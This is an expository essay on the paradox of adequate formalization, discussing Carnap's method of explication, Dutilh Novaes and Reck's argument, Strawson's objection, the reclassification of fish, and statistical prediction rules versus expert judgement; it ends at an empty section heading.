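# The Paradox of Adequate Formalization: Turning Informal Concepts into Mathematics

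## Replacing an informal concept with an exact one

The paradox of adequate formalization is a tension between two demands on a mathematical or logical definition of an informal concept. The definition has to stay close to the concept, or it will define something else. It also has to reveal something that people who use the concept did not already know, or there was little point in writing it. The philosophers Dutilh Novaes and Reck named the tension in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (*Synthese*, online 2015, print 2017), where they write that an adequate formalization is "faithful to the target phenomenon and reveals something new about it". These demands conflict because being faithful is a reason for the definition to match the concept, while revealing something new is a reason for it to differ. The paradox of analysis,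 an older puzzle about philosophical analysis, has the same structure.

Logicians use an exact definition of validity to settle which arguments are valid, and computer scientists use an exact definition of computability to prove that no program can solve certain problems. If such a definition doesn't match the informal concept it replaces, a theorem proved from it is not about that concept, even if the proof is correct.

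Most discussion of the paradox goes back to Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers. Carnap used the word *explication* for the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one that can be used in its place. He called the old concept the *explicandum* and the new one the *explicatum*. He first used the word in 1945, in his writings on probability, and explained the method at length in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which is available in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968).

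Explication is broader than formalization. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives "planet" as a simple example. Until 2006 astronomers had no binding definition, and new discoveries had left them unsure what to count as a planet. The International Astronomical Union then ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This excluded Pluto but kept the other eight familiar planets. The definition uses hardly any mathematics, though Carnap seems to have regarded definition by logical means as the model case. The same questions arise with or without formulas.

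### Clarify, construct, apply

Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe explication as having three steps. Someone first clarifies the informal concept (the explicandum) informally, then constructs an exact replacement (the explicatum), and then applies the replacement in situations where the old concept was used.

Carnap thought philosophers habitually tried to answer questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" before checking that the question was clear enough to work on. He suggested first clarifying the term by giving some examples of the intended use and some of uses not intended, with an informal explanation if it helps. For example, a person looking for an explicatum of "true" might say that they mean the word as it applies to statements and reports, not as in "a true friend". Carnap considered this clarification sufficient when the speaker's meaning was practically clear to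 the listener, meaning that the listener could correctly predict how the speaker would interpret the term in most simple, ordinary cases.

His own work on the confirmation of scientific theories shows what happens without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, tells the story. Scientists often remark that some evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. In 1945 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel pointed out that a few apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. One way to get there is short:

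- Any statement E confirms itself.
- Evidence that confirms a statement also confirms a stronger theory that implies it. So E confirms "E and H", whatever H may be.
- Evidence that confirms a conjunction confirms each of its parts. So E confirms H.

"Confirms" has two meanings here. P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability given E. Under the first meaning, E confirms H when H is likely given E, with P(H | E) above some threshold. Under the second, E confirms H when E makes H more likely than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). The move to "E and H" is sound under the second meaning, because E raises the probability of the conjunction from P(E) × P(H | E) to P(H | E), provided that E was not already certain and does not rule H out. It can fail under the first, since H may be very unlikely given E. The move from the conjunction to H is sound under the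 first meaning, because H is at least as probable as "E and H", but it can fail under the second, because E may have no bearing on H. The absurd conclusion needs both moves, and neither meaning supports both. Carnap drew the distinction in the preface to his second edition of 1962, where he admitted that parts of the first edition had confused the two.

Constructing the explicatum means giving explicit rules for its use, usually in a definition. The third step is harder to find in Carnap. Dutilh Novaes and Reck identify it with what he calls "interpretation", whereas Österblom's doctoral thesis on the method, *Broadening Explication* (2025), counts only two steps, clarification and specification. In Carnap's chapter, "interpretation" is narrower than application and means giving rules that fix what the basic symbols of an axiom system stand for. Some writers on probability believed they had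 explicated the concept when they had only written down axioms. Carnap disagreed, because uninterpreted symbols do not apply to anything.

Carnap also argued that in an ordinary scientific problem both the question and the answer can be exact, but when the problem is to replace an informal concept, the question itself contains an inexact concept. Strictly speaking, it therefore makes no good sense to ask whether a proposed replacement is right. One can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

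### Carnap's four requirements

What makes an explicatum satisfactory? Carnap listed four requirements in 1950, each of which it must meet to a sufficient degree:

1. Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum.
2. Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it with a system of other scientific concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps to formulate many general statements, which are empirical laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.
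4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit, both in its definition and in the laws that contain it.

Similarity had a precursor in the "conditions of material adequacy" that the logician Alfred Tarski set for his definition of truth in the 1930s. Dutilh Novaes (2014) observed in a blog post, *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, that fruitfulness had no precursor in those conditions. She also remarked, before the joint paper, that fruitfulness and similarity are somewhat in tension.

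Carnap ranked simplicity last, as something to consider when candidates do about equally well on the other criteria. Scholars disagree about how he ranked the other three. Dutilh Novaes and Reck take fruitfulness to be arguably the most important, and value exactness for what it contributes to fruitfulness. Österblom objects that Carnap nearly always describes the method as a way of getting more exact concepts, and that in a 1963 reply to critics he called greater precision the "only essential requirement". Carnap's general statements do support Österblom, but his examples suggest that fruitfulness matters more. He noted that psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity by an exactly described test, looked for laws connecting it with other quantities, found none and dropped it. Perhaps the passages fit together best if exactness is a requirement for explication, and fruitfulness is the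 main reason for preferring one exact concept to another.

There is less doubt about similarity, which is a weak requirement. Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", and he defended even zoologists' decision to stop classifying whales as fish. The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson replied that a philosopher who works this way has changed the subject. Carnap's longest illustration concerns warmth and temperature. Suppose someone enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room may feel warmer the second time although the thermometer gives the same reading. People then say they were wrong about the room rather than fault the concept of temperature. Carnap required only that when one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature. He did not require the converse, because a thermometer registers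 differences that nobody can feel.

A concept of temperature could match our sensations more closely if it counted two bodies as having the same temperature whenever no one could feel a difference between them. Carnap considered this concept but rejected it because the ordinary one is simpler to define and appears in simpler laws. So once a definition is similar enough to the informal concept, even simplicity can outweigh a closer fit. The sensation-based concept has a worse defect, which Carnap did not mention. If a long row of bodies runs from cold to hot in steps too small to feel, each body would have the same temperature as its neighbour, but the first and last would have different temperatures.

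This leaves open what the similarity should consist in. For the philosopher W. V. Quine, the new concept has to serve the purposes for which people used the old one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his example, the ordered pair. Mathematicians write (x, y) for two things taken in a certain order, and they need one fact about such pairs: if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. Sets have no order, so {x, y} and {y, x} are the same set, but Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the pair as a set from which the order can be recovered, {{x}, {x, y}}. Here x belongs to both inner sets, and y is the other member of the larger one (or x again, if there is no other). The definition also has consequences that no one had believed about ordered pairs, for instance that {x} is a member of (x, y). Quine considered these harmless, because pairs defined this way still satisfy the condition mathematicians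 need. Carnap did not adopt this or any other standard for all cases; in 1963 he let the choice depend on the explication at hand.

### Covering too much and too little

A more direct test is to compare the extensions of the informal concept and its definition, meaning everything each applies to. A definition *overgenerates* if it covers things that the informal concept excludes, and it *undergenerates* if it misses things that the informal concept includes. Carnap's similarity requirement allows some of each.

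Dutilh Novaes and Reck suggest that first-order Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, does both. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction for every property that its formulas can express. "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers.

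The axioms overgenerate by admitting unintended models, which are structures that satisfy all the axioms but also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. A standard proof that such models exist adds a new name c to the language, along with the endless list of axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite selection from the enlarged system is true of the ordinary numbers if c stands for a large enough one. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of axioms has a model if every finite part of it has one. The enlarged system therefore has a model, in which the element named c is larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest.

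The undergeneration follows from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, some truths about the natural numbers have no proof in it, including a sentence that expresses its consistency.

The unintended models matter if the explicandum was a particular structure, the number sequence, and the unproved truths matter if it was the body of facts about that structure. The clarification step has to settle which of the two the axioms were supposed to capture before a critic can call either mismatch a failure. It is also not obvious that the mismatch should be repaired. Adopting every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would give every truth a proof, but no mechanical procedure could distinguish the axioms from other sentences, so nobody could reliably check a proof. The unintended models would also remain, because the compactness argument works just as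 well for the longer list. Logicians keep the smaller system because they can check its proofs and can prove things about what it leaves out.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck credit Carnap with the remark about unintended models, but his chapter makes a different point. Carnap observed that Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic hold of any collection with the same structure as the number sequence, such as the even numbers, if 2 counts as the successor of 0, 4 as the successor of 2, and so on. The problem here is that nothing links the symbol "5" to the counting of things, not that the collection has extra elements at the far end. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell supplied that link by defining numbers in purely logical terms. They defined three, for example, as the class of all triples. With their definitions one can restate "the number of fingers on my right hand is 5" without any arithmetical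 words and find out whether it is true. Carnap considered this the first exact explication of the ordinary number words. It came thousands of years after people had learned to count, and he was surprised that a concept every child applies correctly had been so hard to explicate.

### Explications in a chain

Exactness comes in degrees, so the explicatum of one explication can become the explicandum of another. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace such a chain through the beginnings of logic. It starts with the debates held in Plato's Academy, which his dialogues presumably reflect. Aristotle turned the practice into a regulated game of question and answer in his *Topics*. The game gave rise to a theoretical notion, the *syllogismos*, which is roughly a deductive argument. Aristotle defined it as an argument in which, once certain things have been posited, "something other than what was laid down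 results by necessity".

The definition gave him a single standard, necessity, that he could apply to an argument no matter who was debating. It left out much of what the debaters did. They also argued from examples, by analogy, and from particular cases to general conclusions, and true premises don't guarantee a true conclusion in any of these.

Aristotle then explicated the definition in turn. The formal system at the start of his *Prior Analytics* admits only sentences that relate one general term to another, and only in four ways: every A is a B, no A is a B, at least one A is a B, or at least one A is not a B. An argument has two such sentences as premises and one as its conclusion. These limits let him go through the possible pairs of premises and determine which yield a conclusion. "All A is B" and "all B is C" yield "all A is C", while "no A is B" and "no B is C" yield nothing about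 A and C. This time the explication excluded some arguments that do meet the standard of necessity. One is "if it is day, it is light; it is day; so it is light", whose premises have the wrong form for the system. In the twentieth century John Corcoran, Timothy Smiley and others explicated Aristotle's system again by rebuilding it in modern notation.

Each version in the chain is fairly close to the one before, but the last is far from a debate in the Academy. A logician may find the modern version faithful to the *Prior Analytics*, while a historian may find that it leaves out most of the practice of debate. So it means little to call a formalization faithful without naming the concept it is meant to capture.

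An examination of any formalization has to begin with the same questions, whether the concept is fish, logical validity, effective calculability (what a person can compute by following fixed rules), the power of an agent, or corrigibility (an AI system's tendency to accept correction and shutdown by its developers). What was the informal concept, and what did people use it for? What did the definition keep, and what did it drop? What was the definition for, since a loss that ruins one project may not matter to another? What could show that the definition fits the concept? Examples can expose a bad fit, as arguments by analogy do for a definition of argument that excludes them. It is much less clear what could establish a good fit, because a proof needs exact premises and the original concept is informal.

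## Whether fidelity and usefulness really conflict

A paradox in the strict sense has premises that seem true and a conclusion that contradicts itself. Dutilh Novaes and Reck do not number their premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. An adequate explicatum matches its explicandum.
2. An adequate explicatum offers something that the explicandum does not.
3. Whatever it offers beyond the explicandum comes from a mismatch between the two.
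4. So an adequate explicatum both matches its explicandum and fails to match it.

The first premise is too strong. Carnap asked only for similarity, and two concepts can be similar and still differ. Dutilh Novaes and Reck accept this, so their case for a deeper conflict rests on the claim about mismatch. They argue that if a new concept gives people knowledge the old one could not, the two must differ somewhere. They conclude that imperfect similarity is "the very goal of a fruitful explication", not just a tolerable defect.

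### Three kinds of mismatch

The conclusion is a contradiction only if the concepts match and fail to match in the same respect. An explicatum can differ from its explicandum in extension, in meaning, or in what a person can do with it, and a difference in one respect does not always imply a difference in the others. Similarly, a phone map can show the same streets as a paper map and also find routes.

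Salt, one of Carnap's examples, shows how fidelity and usefulness can differ. Miranda Vilchis (2019), in *Carnapian Explication and the Canberra Plan's Conceptual Analysis*, notes that "salt" and the chemist's "NaCl" can have the same extension. They hardly have the same meaning, since people seasoned and preserved food with salt for thousands of years before anyone had heard of sodium. They also differ in use. A chemist can use the formula NaCl and atomic weights to calculate that sodium makes up about 39 per cent of the mass of salt, which nobody could work out just from thinking of salt as a white substance that seasons food.

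Dutilh Novaes and Reck explain in a note that by mismatch they mean a difference in "a certain capacity", the explicatum's capacity for generating new knowledge, and not directly a difference in concepts or meanings. This makes the claim about mismatch true, but it adds almost nothing to the second premise, because any concept that offers something new has a capacity the old one lacked. It also removes the conflict with the first premise, because a concept that does everything the old one did, and more, fully meets Carnap's similarity requirement.

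Fidelity and usefulness really conflict only if the new capacity comes from a change in extension or meaning. Sometimes it does, as when astronomers got a principled classification of the solar system partly by excluding Pluto. But the argument works only if this happens every time, so one faithful definition that yields something new is enough to refute it.

### Theorems hidden in a definition

Odd numbers provide one. Anybody can test whether a heap of pebbles is odd by pairing them off and looking for one left over. In algebra, a number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Here k counts the pairs and 1 is the pebble left over, so the definition covers exactly the numbers that the pairing test picks out. Now square such a number:

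(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k(k + 1) + 1

If an odd number is defined as one of the form 2k + 1, its square is 4k(k + 1) + 1. Either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8. The square of every odd number therefore leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, as 9, 25 and 49 do. Few people who can identify odd numbers by pairing off pebbles know this. The definition led to this result without changing which numbers count as odd.

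Plutarch already knew an equivalent fact about triangular numbers, the numbers of pebbles that can form a triangle, so algebra was arguably not needed. But Dutilh Novaes and Reck also count a definition as fruitful if people could have reached its results without it only "with much more difficulty". The algebraic definition meets this standard because it lets people replace a clever arrangement of pebbles with two lines of routine calculation.

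Gottlob Frege thought good definitions work this way. Kant had held that analytic judgements, which are true by virtue of the concepts in them, do not extend our knowledge. *Frege on the Purpose of Definitions* describes this as the view that they are "epistemically trivial". Frege replied in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) that a definition contains its consequences as a seed contains a plant, not as a house contains its beams. He considered a definition worthless if mathematicians could omit it without leaving a gap in their proofs.

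This seems to conflict with Frege's view that a definition is an abbreviation, from which nothing follows "that could not be inferred without it". Boddy, in *Frege's unification*, explains the apparent inconsistency by distinguishing two kinds of definition in his work. In the *Foundations*, Frege analysed a word that mathematicians already used, "number", and looked for a purely logical way to express its content. In his later *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, he entered essentially the same definitions into a formal system as abbreviations and tried to derive arithmetic there, but the derivation failed because one of his basic laws led to a contradiction. The same distinction applies to odd numbers. A mathematician can delete the word "odd" from the proof above without losing anything, but the proof depends on the expression 2k + 1. Finding that expression was the fruitful step, because it shows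 a structure that the word does not.

None of this explains why some definitions lead to important theorems and others to trivial ones. Jamie Tappenden, whose 1995 study of Frege's fruitful concepts Dutilh Novaes and Reck cite, considered it extremely hard to say how analytic judgements can extend knowledge as far as major mathematical innovations do. Testing the paradox requires only the weaker point that a faithful definition can have consequences nobody had noticed. Dutilh Novaes even seems to assume this point in an earlier statement of the tension. In *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, she called a formalization more fruitful if it "reveals aspects of the informal concept", and a definition can reveal those aspects only where it matches the concept.

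### The paradox of analysis

It is still possible that every useful definition differs in meaning from the concept it defines. C. H. Langford raised this problem in 1942, in an essay on the philosopher G. E. Moore, and apparently gave the paradox of analysis its name. The argument is that no analysis can be both correct and informative. For example, if "brother" and "male sibling" mean the same, analyzing a brother as a male sibling amounts to saying that a brother is a brother. If they differ in meaning, the analysis is wrong.

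Carnap responded to the exchange between Langford and Moore in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). His solution requires the two expressions in an analysis to apply to the same things in every possible case, but allows them to differ in structure. "Brother" is a single word, for example, while "male sibling" combines two. The analysis is correct because both expressions apply to the same things, and it is informative because their structures differ. The same explanation works for "odd" and "of the form 2k + 1".

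Explication was his more radical answer. Dutilh Novaes and Reck, following a referee's suggestion, think he may have introduced it in 1945 in direct response to Langford. Someone who explicates a concept does not claim that the old and new concepts are identical, and so does not have to explain how an identity can be informative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly classes explication as "transformative" analysis, as opposed to analysis that breaks a concept into its parts.

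For Dutilh Novaes and Reck this does not end the conflict, because without some similarity nothing would make the explicatum an explicatum of that particular concept. Another referee suggested speaking less dramatically of a trade-off between criteria. They reject this in their last note, arguing that similarity remains significant and so something stronger than a trade-off is involved. This is a weak reason, because people trade one thing off against another only when both matter to them. Someone who wants a car to be cheap and reliable faces no paradox, even if reliable cars usually cost more. To establish anything stronger, Dutilh Novaes and Reck would have to show that every gain in fruitfulness reduces similarity, but the definition of odd numbers is fruitful without any loss of similarity.

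A more persistent difficulty is telling whether an unexpected consequence of a definition is a discovery about the informal concept or a sign that the definition does not fit it. Mathematicians do not regard the side effects of Kuratowski's definition as discoveries about ordered pairs. The theorem about odd squares is a discovery, because anyone can check instances of it with pebbles. Where no such check exists, a more surprising result gives more reason to suspect the definition, even though a faithful definition can have surprising consequences.

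### Strawson's objection

Strawson's charge that explication changes the subject is more specific than a complaint that Carnap's replacements are too dissimilar to the original concepts, as Pinder (2018) shows in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. Strawson was concerned with problems in which seemingly sound reasoning about ordinary concepts leads to an unacceptable conclusion. To solve such a problem, a philosopher has to find the mistake and explain why it did not look like one.

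Pinder builds an example from Strawson's remarks. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. So it seems that the plate is neither warm nor cold, and has no property of that sort. If they talk about temperature instead, the argument fails. A thermometer reading need not agree with how a thing feels, so Jessica or Luke may be mistaken. But this does not show that people can be mistaken about warmth in the same way, or explain why the original argument was convincing. Perhaps people use "warm" both to describe objects and to report sensations, whereas physicists designed the concept of temperature only to describe objects. The puzzle would then come from mixing the two purposes, and the concept of temperature would avoid the puzzle without explaining it.

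Strawson allowed that a definition closer to the ordinary concept could help, but he thought it would contribute little. Anyone who proposes it has to explain in ordinary words where it agrees with the old concept and where it departs from it, which requires an accurate description of the old concept. Strawson thought that this description clears up the puzzle. So a definition far from the ordinary concept does not address a puzzle of this kind, and a close one is barely needed to solve it. This is a more damaging form of the paradox of adequate formalization because it does not assume that the definition must match and mismatch the concept in the same respect.

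Carnap replied in 1963 by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices instead uses a microtome, an instrument made for cutting them, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, pointed out that this is because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas the problem of Strawson's philosopher is about ordinary language. Carnap's reply works for the astronomers, who wanted to classify the bodies of the solar system rather than understand the everyday word "planet", but it does not help someone who is puzzled about warmth.

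Maher offered a different defence. Suppose a philosopher wants to know whether some ordinary sentence S is true. The philosopher can define exact counterparts for its concepts, use them to write a corresponding sentence S′, and find out whether S′ is true. This doesn't settle whether S is true, but it can help in several ways. Trying to write S′ may expose an ambiguity in S. If the exact concepts have agreed with the ordinary ones in other cases, there is some reason to expect them to agree here. The philosopher can also translate the proof or disproof of S′ back into ordinary terms and check whether it is still convincing.

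His example is a claim by the French philosopher Jean Nicod that finding something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. A black crow, for instance, would support "All crows are black". Anyone who tries to write this with probabilities soon notices that the claim leaves out what else is known, which can change the effect of the evidence. The statistician I. J. Good described such a case in 1967. Suppose we know there are either 100 black crows and no others, or 1,000 black crows and one white one, with a million other birds in either case. We pick a bird at random and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the second case, so seeing a black crow makes it less probable that all crows are black.

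Hempel and Good disagreed about whether Nicod's claim holds when there is no background evidence. Maher defined an exact concept of confirmation that, he argued, corresponds well to the ordinary one in other cases. He proved that Nicod's claim is false for the exact concept, and found that the proof also made intuitive sense in ordinary terms. He took this as a good argument that Nicod was wrong about confirmation in the ordinary sense.

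The argument depends on the two concepts being similar, because any difference between them would be a reason to doubt that the result carries over from the new concept to the old one. So when the aim is to learn something about the old concept, a definition is useful because it is faithful, which is the opposite of what the premise about mismatch implies.

Pinder concludes that this answers half of Strawson's objection. Maher has to keep using the ordinary concept alongside the exact one to compare them, so he has not replaced it, and the objection to replacement stands. But the argument needs a proved result about the exact concept, so Strawson was wrong to give that concept such a minor role. Philosophers who side with Strawson are less convinced, and *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* presents the problem he raised as still unsolved.

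A replacement can also deal with a puzzle if the puzzle arises again for the new concept. Pinder's example is the argument that you do not know you are sitting in your armchair, because you cannot rule out that you are having a vivid dream. Some philosophers define knowledge so that the standard for knowing something varies with the conversation. On this definition, each step is sound in some conversation, but the whole argument is not sound in any one conversation. If so, people find the argument convincing because they do not notice the standard shifting. Other philosophers define knowledge in terms of beliefs formed by a reliable process. On this definition, you may well know that you are in your armchair, but merely adopting it does not explain why the argument seemed sound, so only this second replacement is open to Strawson's charge.

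### Fidelity to a purpose

Dutilh Novaes and Reck suggest that fidelity could mean continuity of purpose rather than sameness of extension or meaning. They consider this perhaps the most promising option for a pragmatist and the one philosophers have explored least. Georg Brun had already given an example, which Pinder takes up. A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence says. Some philosophers define it as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which the sentence is true. A person may be certain that no proposition is a set, and so believe that the old and new concepts have no instance in common. They can still accept the definition if the sets serve the purposes that propositions served. For instance, one proposition implies another when every world in its set is also in the other's set. If we compared only extensions, we would have to call this definition a complete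 failure, so extension cannot be the general measure of fidelity.

*Carnap's Geometrical Methodology* (De Benedetto, 2023) develops this idea into an account of explication. For De Benedetto, an explication links the functions of an old concept with those of a new one, relative to a task, and the requirements people set for the task determine which new concepts are acceptable. Tarski wanted his definition of truth to keep one function of the ordinary word, which is to express that what a sentence says agrees with the facts. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. He also wanted to use the concept in fully formalized languages and without metaphysical assumptions. Aristotle's notion of truth performs the same function but does not meet these further requirements. On this account, a definition can be both faithful, because it keeps an old function, and new, because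 it performs that function in a different way or setting.

Pinder instead measures fruitfulness by the theorist's own aim, partly following Dutilh Novaes and Reck's remark that an explication should produce new knowledge about the phenomenon. If the aim is to understand the old concept, and this requires a definition close to it, then that closeness is part of what makes the definition fruitful. If the aim is scientific, closeness matters only as far as the science requires it. Pinder was answering Strawson, not the paradox, but his proposal would remove the conflict for anyone with a single aim. Many people have two aims. Computer scientists want a definition of computability that supports theorems, and they want those theorems to be true of what a person can calculate by following rules. Turing's definition may satisfy both aims. Where no definition does, the theorist still faces a conflict,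 now between aims rather than criteria.

Appealing to purposes is risky because most concepts serve several. Someone defending a definition can name whichever purpose it serves and call it faithful on that basis. Temperature is a faithful replacement for "warm" if the purpose was to compare objects, but a poor one if it was to report how they feel. Carnap said that an explicatum can serve "the same purposes" as the ordinary concept, but Dutilh Novaes and Reck observe that this requires a firm grasp of what those purposes were. Choosing the purpose should therefore be part of the initial clarification. If people choose it only after seeing what the definition leaves out, the fact that the definition serves it is little evidence of fit.

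Brun describes explication as conceptual re-engineering, the deliberate introduction of a concept that resembles an existing one and is more useful for a given task. People rarely go through its steps once in a fixed order. They go back and revise when an attempt at a definition shows that the informal concept was ambiguous, or that no definition can meet all the requirements. Miranda Vilchis reports that Brun has also suggested that explication and reflective equilibrium are two aspects of one method. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases to each other until they agree.

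If so, a mismatch does not always count against the definition, because people can also change their minds about the informal concept. Someone persuaded by Good's crows does this when they give up the belief that a matching instance always supports a law. But then the first premise of the paradox no longer has a fixed target, and people could make almost any definition fit by changing their judgements. De Benedetto points to a safeguard against this, which is that an explicatum never entirely replaces the old concept, because people still need it to judge how well the explication succeeded. The crow example is persuasive because anyone can follow it using the ordinary idea of evidence. But when people change a judgement only because a definition requires it, their new agreement is not evidence that the definition fits.

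## Fish and statistical prediction rules

People once used "fish" for roughly any animal that lives in water, so by the rules of their language they were right to call a whale a fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with a much narrower one, which Carnap called *Piscis* to distinguish the two. It covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. This excludes whales and seals, which are warm-blooded and breathe air, and starfish, crayfish and cuttlefish, which have no backbone.

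Carnap held that zoologists changed a rule of language, rather than refuting an old belief, when they stopped classifying whales as fish, although discoveries about animals gave them the reason. They could have chosen another exact concept, Piscis*, that included whales and seals and so stayed closer to ordinary usage. They chose the concept of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills because these animals have many other properties in common, while animals that live in water have few.

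Carnap did not list the general statements that this made possible, but *The science of life*, a popular survey of biology, gives two. Fish breathe water, and their fins lack the five-toed plan that underlies the limbs of land vertebrates. Aquatic mammals must surface for air, and their paddles are modified land-animal limbs. The statement about breathing adds little, since the definition of Piscis already includes gills, but the one about fins is a discovery, because the definition does not mention limbs. It would be false for Piscis*, and zoologists would have to add an exception for whales and seals, as they would for statements about blood, bones and lungs. This is why Carnap thought a closer match would have been worse.

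The number of true general statements a concept allows cannot be the whole measure of it, though. Every Piscis is also a fish in the old sense, so anything true of all fish in that sense is true of every Piscis. Narrowing a concept therefore never loses such statements, and "trout" would allow more of them than Piscis does. Piscis is a good concept because it covers tens of thousands of species that still have a lot in common.

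### How well Piscis fits

Österblom doubts that zoologists could have defined Piscis* as exactly as Piscis, because some animals live in the sea only part of the time. Seals, for example, give birth on land or ice. Dupré's *Are Whales Fish?* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's popular definition of a fish as an animal "living exclusively in the water", which would exclude seals, although Carnap counted them as fish under the old concept. So the ordinary concept was less clear than Carnap's example suggests.

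The everyday concept of fish has also changed. Most people now exclude whales, and Dupré, who once argued that whales are perfectly respectable fish, now doubts that anyone could show such a well-established exclusion to be wrong. Piscis therefore fits today's everyday concept better than the old one. But this is poor evidence that the definition was faithful, because zoology was at least partly responsible for the change in usage.

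Carnap's definition also covers too much. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, lives in water, is a cold-blooded vertebrate and normally keeps its gills for life, but it has legs and toes, and zoologists class it as an amphibian. A later definition, reproduced by museum-digital, excludes it by requiring that fish lack limbs with digits. This corrects the extension but has a small drawback, because part of what was a discovery about fins is now true by definition.

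Biologists now go further and prefer groups that contain an ancestor and all its descendants. Land vertebrates descend from lobe-finned fish, so no such group can contain all the fish without also containing frogs, cows and people. Fish in the traditional sense are therefore no longer a formal group in biology. Nate Soares, the head of an AI research institute, pointed out in a 2021 Twitter thread, quoted in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, that mammals are fish if "fish" is defined by ancestry. This definition counts whales as fish again, along with humans.

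None of this makes the old concept useful for zoology. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* makes Carnap's point using dolphins. Finned, swimming animals resemble one another because they adapted to the same habitat, but they are much less alike in other respects. The word "fish" is still useful where only the shared habitat matters. Carnap said that Piscis replaces "fish" in scientific language but cannot replace it everywhere.

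Fish is a real example of gaining something by changing a concept's extension, which always happens according to the premise about mismatch. Dutilh Novaes and Reck note that it is not formalization in the strict sense. They turn to psychology for evidence that formulas themselves can improve on ordinary thinking.

### Formulas against experts

A statistical prediction rule is a simple formula, based on past cases, that turns a few facts about a new case into a prediction. Grove and Meehl contrast such formal methods with informal ones, in which a human judge reaches a conclusion "in the head". Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared the two in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954).

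Dutilh Novaes and Reck take their account of Meehl's book from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that Meehl reviewed 20 studies and that in a typical one a formula predicted students' grades more accurately than 11 of 14 trained counsellors. The extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that Meehl was more cautious. He counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one judged their relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

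It is correct that the formula predicted grades better than 11 of the 14 counsellors, but the counsellors were graduate students. They forecast the first-year grades of 543 students after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour, and they also had test scores and a four-page personal inventory. The formula used only high-school rank and one aptitude test, with weights taken from an earlier group of students. The other three counsellors did better than the formula, though not significantly. In a similar study at Minnesota, four of the five counsellors had doctorates and the result was roughly a tie. The counsellors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the formula.

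Meehl pointed out several weaknesses in the evidence. Little was known about how skilled some of the clinicians were. Some researchers had tested a formula on the same people whose records they had used to set its weights, which makes a formula look better than it is. Nearly all the studies predicted one of three outcomes: success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from psychosis.

Later research supports his conclusion but not the summary that Dutilh Novaes and Reck give. They write that formulas do better in about 60 per cent of cases and equally well in the rest, and they cite Grove and Meehl's 1996 article. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports the results of two later meta-analyses, one by William Grove and colleagues and one by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues:

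| Source | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutilh Novaes and Reck's summary | about 60% | about 40% | none |
| Grove and colleagues (2000), 136 predictions | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | 10% |

So formulas outperform experts about half the time and occasionally do worse. When the two perform equally well, the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper to use, as it usually is.

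Dutilh Novaes and Reck discuss two rules in more detail. The Goldberg rule, named after the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, classifies psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic from their answers to a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. It adds the scores on three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and counts the patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more. Dutilh Novaes and Reck, following the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, report that the rule is right for 70 per cent of patients, compared with 55 to 67 per cent for experts.

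The other rule is the economist Orley Ashenfelter's formula for red Bordeaux. Merchants sell these wines young, although the best need many years to mature, so buyers have to guess what a vintage will eventually be worth. Ashenfelter predicted this from the summer temperature and the rainfall at harvest and in the previous winter. Dutilh Novaes and Reck credit the formula with more than 90 per cent accuracy, well above that of forecasts based on the prices of the young wines, which depend largely on expert tasters. It is unclear what this percentage means, because a price forecast can be close without being exactly right. Kahneman reports a correlation above 0.90 between predicted and actual prices, which means that the formula accounts for a little over 80 per cent of the variation in price.

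### Why simple rules do well

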